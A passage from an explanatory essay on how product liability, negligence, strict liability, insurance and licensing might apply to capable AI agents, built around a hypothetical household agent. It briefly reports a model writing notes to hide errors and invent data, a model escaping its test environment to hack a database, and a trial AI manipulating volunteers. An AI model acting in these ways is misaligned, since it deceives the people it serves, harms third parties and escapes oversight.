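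Greater capability can also make it easier to show what the system contributed to the harm. If only Version 3 could have carried out the attack, its maker can't argue that another agent would have done the same. But rivals may catch up, and the maker could then argue again that refusing would have made no difference, even though the attack is just as dangerous.

The evidence may also become less reliable. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that during its development, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users and, in some cases, to invent missing data. If Version 3 did this, it might write in its summary of the night that the oxygen machine had already failed. The grandfather would then need a separate record, which the agent could not alter, of the commands it sent.

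## Proposals to change or replace the defect tests for highly capable AI

Under the American design test, the maker of Version 3 can leave out the added safeguard, even though Version 3 does 100 times as much harm as Version 1. Some scholars would keep the defect requirement but change how courts apply it. Nguyen, for example, would divide cases between two tests, and Geistfeld would ask what consumers expect after an adequate warning. Other proposals go further. Several bills would declare AI a product by statute, and one of them applies only to AI above a certain level of capability. One law professor would rely mainly on negligence, and another on strict liability that requires no defect.

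### A capability threshold

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill that the institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published in July 2026 for American states to adopt. It covers only "frontier" models, which must meet two conditions:

- the model can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning
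- if it operated without meaningful human control, it could cause death, substantial injury or illness, severe psychological harm, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill excludes AI that a company designs and uses for a single well-defined task in a restricted setting.

If a model meets the definition, courts must treat it as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, even when the developer sells it as an online service. The developer can't argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It can avoid liability by proving that another company changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) doesn't count. A victim can claim the full loss from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a legally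 sufficient cause of the harm. Contracts that shift the developer's liability onto its customers are void.

The victim still has to prove a defect. The bill keeps each state's existing tests but tells courts to consider three more things:

- whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time
- whether safety measures were "commensurate with the model's capabilities and foreseeable risks"
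- whether the developer's testing was reasonable, given those capabilities

Developers must keep the relevant records for at least six years. If they can't produce them, the court may assume that the missing records would have counted against them.

The threshold would probably do little to separate the versions of the household agent. Version 1 only keeps a calendar and drafts messages, but a general-purpose model inside it might be able to talk a vulnerable person into self-harm, which would be enough to meet the definition. The factors that courts must consider matter more. Asking before each payment may be enough control for Version 2. Version 3 writes and runs programs at night, when a stop button in an app is little use to a sleeping family. Under the bill, a control that nobody can practically use does not rule out a defect. This rule would help the grandfather whose oxygen machine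 Version 3 switched off. But the bill leaves unclear whether a court could excuse a missing control because adding it would cost too much.

The bill names no agency to measure capability, so a judge or jury would have to decide in each lawsuit whether the model met the definition, after hearing experts from both sides. Two courts could disagree about the same model. The bill's one number, a training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, helps define a frontier developer, not a frontier model. It is in brackets so that states can change it.

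Developers could fairly object that they wouldn't know in advance whether the law covered them. But the definition is so broad that most general-purpose models clearly meet it, and a mistake about a borderline model is not disastrous, because calling a model a product does not make it defective. That breadth also means the threshold would not single out the most dangerous systems.

### Declaring AI a product

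The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, has no capability threshold and would classify AI systems in general as products. Durbin said it would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). According to National Law Review, a developer could be liable on four grounds: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty (a specific promise about the product), and strict liability.

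The bill's design test, reproduced on congress.wiki, closely follows Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), including its requirement to prove a reasonable alternative design. The bill makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design but, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out, does not define the term. The strict liability ground covers products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took care.

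For Version 3, the design ground would give the same result as the Restatement. The grandfather would have a better claim under the strict liability ground, whose wording resembles the old Section 402A. But American courts disagreed for decades about what makes a design "unreasonably dangerous", and the bill could revive that disagreement for AI.

The bill also does little about products that change after sale. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the bill addresses this by making deployers (companies that use somebody else's AI) liable if they substantially alter or misuse the system. That doesn't help the family if their agent learned its dangerous behavior by itself, because the design ground depends on what the developer could have done "at the time of sale or distribution".

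The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as introduced. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

A New Jersey bill on chatbots, A5607, has made more progress. A member of the General Assembly introduced it on October 5, 2026, and two weeks later a committee reported it favourably and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The bill would expressly open chatbots to product liability claims. Supporters say it follows EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill the privacy group wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay. Classifying chatbots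 as products would not by itself change New Jersey's defect test. If the state's 1987 statute continued to apply, makers could still use its defence for products with no feasible safer design.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill that a state representative introduced in February, would change the test itself by making a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, "regardless of whether the chatbot provider exercised all reasonable care". Read literally, the official summary means that a user could win without proving a defect. However, the summary also describes chatbots as products for strict liability "as other product liability actions", and courts normally require a defect in those actions. If the household agent counts as a chatbot, the grandfather might win as one of its users. The family of the hospital patient who died when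 criminals used Version 3 to stop the ventilators probably could not, because the patient never used it.

Ulmer and colleagues argue that such bills mostly extend existing liability to companies that thought they were exempt. A chatbot company could no longer hope to end a case early by arguing that it sells a service.

The main objection to acting state by state is that companies would face many different rules. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argued this in 2025 in support of a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, adding that small developers would suffer most. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that a moratorium threatened to leave "a regulatory vacuum". Makers of cars and ladders already cope with defect tests that vary by state, which supports Weil's reply, although a small software company may have less money for lawyers than a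 carmaker.

### Negligence as the main basis

Ramakrishnan is open to treating AI as a product but thinks negligence should be the main basis for liability. One reason is that product liability requires a sale or other commercial distribution, and AI can do serious harm without either. A thief might steal a badly guarded model, or a spy might intercept a copy on its way to a government laboratory. A model can also cause harm while its developer is using it internally. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing escaped from its closed environment and hacked another company's database. Negligence law can cover all these cases because it applies to careless conduct in general.

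Defect tests can also make a case depend on irrelevant technical details. Suppose the maker of Version 3 runs a second model to watch for misuse, and that model misses the attack on the hospital. If the second model is part of the product, the patient's family can sue over a defect in it. If it runs separately and checks everything the company's models do, they may not be able to. In a negligence claim, the court would ask only whether the company took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's bill would deal with part of this problem by letting a court count poor testing or monitoring towards a finding of defect.

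Negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. Breaking into a payment system is a crime, so this duty might cover much of the financial loss from Version 3's worst accident. The victims would still have to show that the maker was careless, but a malfunction rule like the one Ramakrishnan also proposes would help them get to a jury.

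### Strict liability without a defect

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and create large risks for other people even when everyone is careful. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was. The neighbour doesn't have to prove that the keeper was careless or that the cage was defective.

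Weil argues that negligence courts ask overly narrow questions. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that did the usual testing and training would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that people could bypass the safeguards. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so the best current practice may not be good enough, and the responsible choice may be to wait. A developer that has to pay for all the harm has a reason to wait, and it knows more about its own system than a regulator does.

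Ramakrishnan replies that a negligence court can find the release itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. If a developer told a jury that nobody could have prevented its model from behaving dangerously, the jury might ask why the developer released it. This is a good answer for an AI system that nobody should sell. It is less useful for Version 3, whose value far exceeds its expected harm. A court would probably find it reasonable to sell that agent, in which case only strict liability would make the maker pay.

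The main argument against strict liability is that it discourages developers from providing benefits they can't charge for. Suppose that answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine produces, per user, $10 of benefit for users and their families, $1 of revenue for the developer, and an average of $3 of harm because a few people misuse the answers. Society gains $7 if the model answers. Under strict liability the developer loses $2, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence the developer can let the model answer without being liable for the harm, as long as answering is reasonable.

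Weil has argued elsewhere that governments should reward such benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision, since the developer could accept the money and still train the model to refuse. Only a subsidy for that particular kind of answer would help, and no government could manage thousands of such subsidies. The objection seems strong for medical information, which many people need, but weaker for the household agent's ability to break into computer networks, which few families need.

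Courts would also have trouble applying strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI under existing doctrine. They have generally imposed this liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. The Restatement excludes activities in common usage, and developing AI with dangerous abilities may become common. It also covers only physical harm, which leaves out most of the loss from an attack on a payment system. A legislature could change these rules, but it would still have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself seems clearly to qualify, but it is harder to say whether the law should cover one that only finds weaknesses in complicated code.

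Even if the law covered Version 3, the grandfather might not benefit. A tiger's owner is strictly liable if it bites a visitor, but not if the visitor slips on its water bowl. A court might similarly limit the maker's strict liability to the dangers that led the law to cover advanced AI, such as large cyberattacks, and treat the incident with the oxygen machine as an ordinary accident.

### The American Law Institute's project

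The American Law Institute may influence which of these approaches American courts adopt, as it did when many states took up its design test. Geistfeld is the reporter, or lead drafter, of its project on civil liability for AI, which began in 2024. The project will produce "principles", which recommend to both legislatures and courts what the law should be. The institute's council and members must both approve its texts, which usually takes years, and no approved text on AI appears to exist as of early December 2026.

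It is too early to tell what the project will recommend. The ALI Adviser, the institute's website about its projects, carries a summary of Ramakrishnan's case for negligence, but that does not mean the institute endorses it. Geistfeld's own proposal would keep a form of strict liability for malfunctions.

### When the maker cannot pay

Liability of any kind deters much less when the harm exceeds the maker's wealth. Version 3's yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of a $150 billion disaster accounts for $150 of its $200 in expected harm per user. Suppose the maker could pay at most $15 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected payout for the disaster would then be at most $15 million a year, or $15 per user.

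| Version 3, dollars per user per year | Expected harm | Expected payment by the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Routine accidents | 50 | 50 |
| Disaster | 150 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 65 |

The maker therefore faces only $65 of the $200, even if the law makes it liable for everything and every victim sues successfully. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $135.

This can remove the maker's reason to add a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose the safeguard cost $40 instead of $60 and made both kinds of accident a quarter less likely. It would prevent $50 of harm, but the maker would save only $12.50 on routine accidents and $3.75 on the disaster, so it would leave the safeguard out. If the safeguard made the disaster a quarter smaller instead of less likely, the maker would save nothing on the disaster, because both the original $150 billion of damage and the reduced $112.5 billion are more than it could pay.

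The maker will never profit from spending more than $15 per user on a precaution that prevents only the disaster. If restricting Version 3's programming skill to approved customers cost $70 per user and prevented $100 of harm, as assumed earlier, the public would gain $30, but the maker would spend $70 to save $10.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in this situation, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing and so can protect itself from bankruptcy. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety programmes.

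| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society. Under strict liability, however, the developer prefers the basic programme, which costs it $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Negligence improves matters if the court requires the advanced programme, because the developer would rather spend $50 million on that programme and owe nothing than bear the basic programme's total cost of $60 million.

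But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, the developer still does better financially by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy, because $60 million is less than $200 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, but on these figures the incentive is strong enough only for the cheaper one.

#### Insurance

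A law could require the maker of Version 3 to insure against the full $150 billion. An insurer would charge about $150 per user for the disaster, plus its own costs. If the insurer cut the $150 charge by a quarter for a maker that added the safeguard, the maker would save $37.50 per user on insurance and $12.50 on routine accidents. The total saving of $50 would exceed the safeguard's $40 cost, so the maker would add it.

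Without such a law, the maker has little reason to buy this much insurance, because cover above $15 billion would protect victims rather than its own assets. Insurers may also refuse to sell it. They have no accident records for a disaster that has never happened, and a $150 billion claim could bankrupt them too. If the maker could get only enough insurance to pay $50 billion in total, it would face $100 of the $200 in harm. That is better than $65, but other people would still bear half the harm. Weil adds that regulators would have to estimate the most harm a system could do before setting the amount of insurance, and that insurers would need similar evaluations to set prices.

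In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes it easier for victims of a nuclear accident to get compensation but caps what operators have to pay. Weil opposes a cap for AI because it would weaken developers' incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

#### Punitive damages

Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation, usually to punish or deter. Weil would use them after "near misses", accidents that did limited harm but showed that much worse could have happened. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a system that would manipulate people might have caused a catastrophe.

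For Version 3, punitive damages would have to make up the missing $135 per user, or $135 million a year. The amount needed for each near miss depends on how often they occur.

| Near misses for each disaster | Average time between near misses | Punitive damages needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | $135 million |
| 100 | 10 years | $1.35 billion |
| 10 | 100 years | $13.5 billion |
| 5 | 200 years | $27 billion |

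The maker could not pay the last amount, and the amount above it would take nearly everything it had. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve advanced AI systems before release, as they do medicines.

The proposal would also require a large change in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. For a near miss that caused $1 million of injuries, this suggests a limit of roughly $9 million, far below the $135 million in the first row. A legislature could relax the rule about outrageous conduct but not the constitutional limit.

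A maker might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without making a disaster any less likely. Courts could reduce this problem by awarding punitive damages only when the precaution that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of disaster. They would need good evidence of how the small accident and the risk of disaster are connected.

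#### Licensing

A licensing system would not depend on how much the maker could pay after a disaster. A regulator could bar the maker from selling Version 3 until it restricted the agent's programming skill. The maker would probably accept the $70 cost of the restriction rather than lose its sales.

However, the regulator would need to know whether the restriction was worthwhile, and the maker has most of the evidence. If the regulator banned Version 3 by mistake, each user would lose an agent worth $4,800 a year, net of expected harm. Weil doubts that any regulator can write rules that make frontier AI safe, short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain capability, and therefore prefers to rely mainly on liability.

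### Regulation before anyone is hurt

Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough for the most advanced AI. The main reason, besides the payment problem, is that liability can discourage developers from studying their own systems, since what they find may become evidence against them. Strict liability would not solve this, because a victim who can show that the company knew of the danger may still win punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering.

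Liability can encourage companies to release models in a more dangerous way. If a company runs a model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that criminals used it to attack a hospital. Victims will find it much harder to prove which model the criminals used if the company lets anyone download it. Strict liability therefore gives the company a reason to offer the model for download, which is riskier for everybody else. A negligence rule gives it less reason to do so, because a jury might consider that choice careless.

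A company that expects to go bankrupt also has less to lose from another accident. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer facing an enormous claim might rush out a more powerful and profitable system before the court decides the case, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Legislatures could reduce some of these problems. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. Directors of a company that hired no such evaluators could also be personally liable after a catastrophe. But these penalties would come after the harm, so Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, with officials or independent experts checking their work. In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged,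 but now thinks they are emerging.

The regulator might be weak or too close to the industry, since most of the leading experts work for the companies it would supervise. Ramakrishnan would therefore keep tort law as a backstop. If a regulator approved Version 3 by mistake, the hospital patient's family could still sue. The maker would probably cite the approval in its defence, so a licensing law would need to settle how much it counts in court. One possible answer, in the Future of Life Institute's bill, is that complying with regulations does not by itself defeat a claim.
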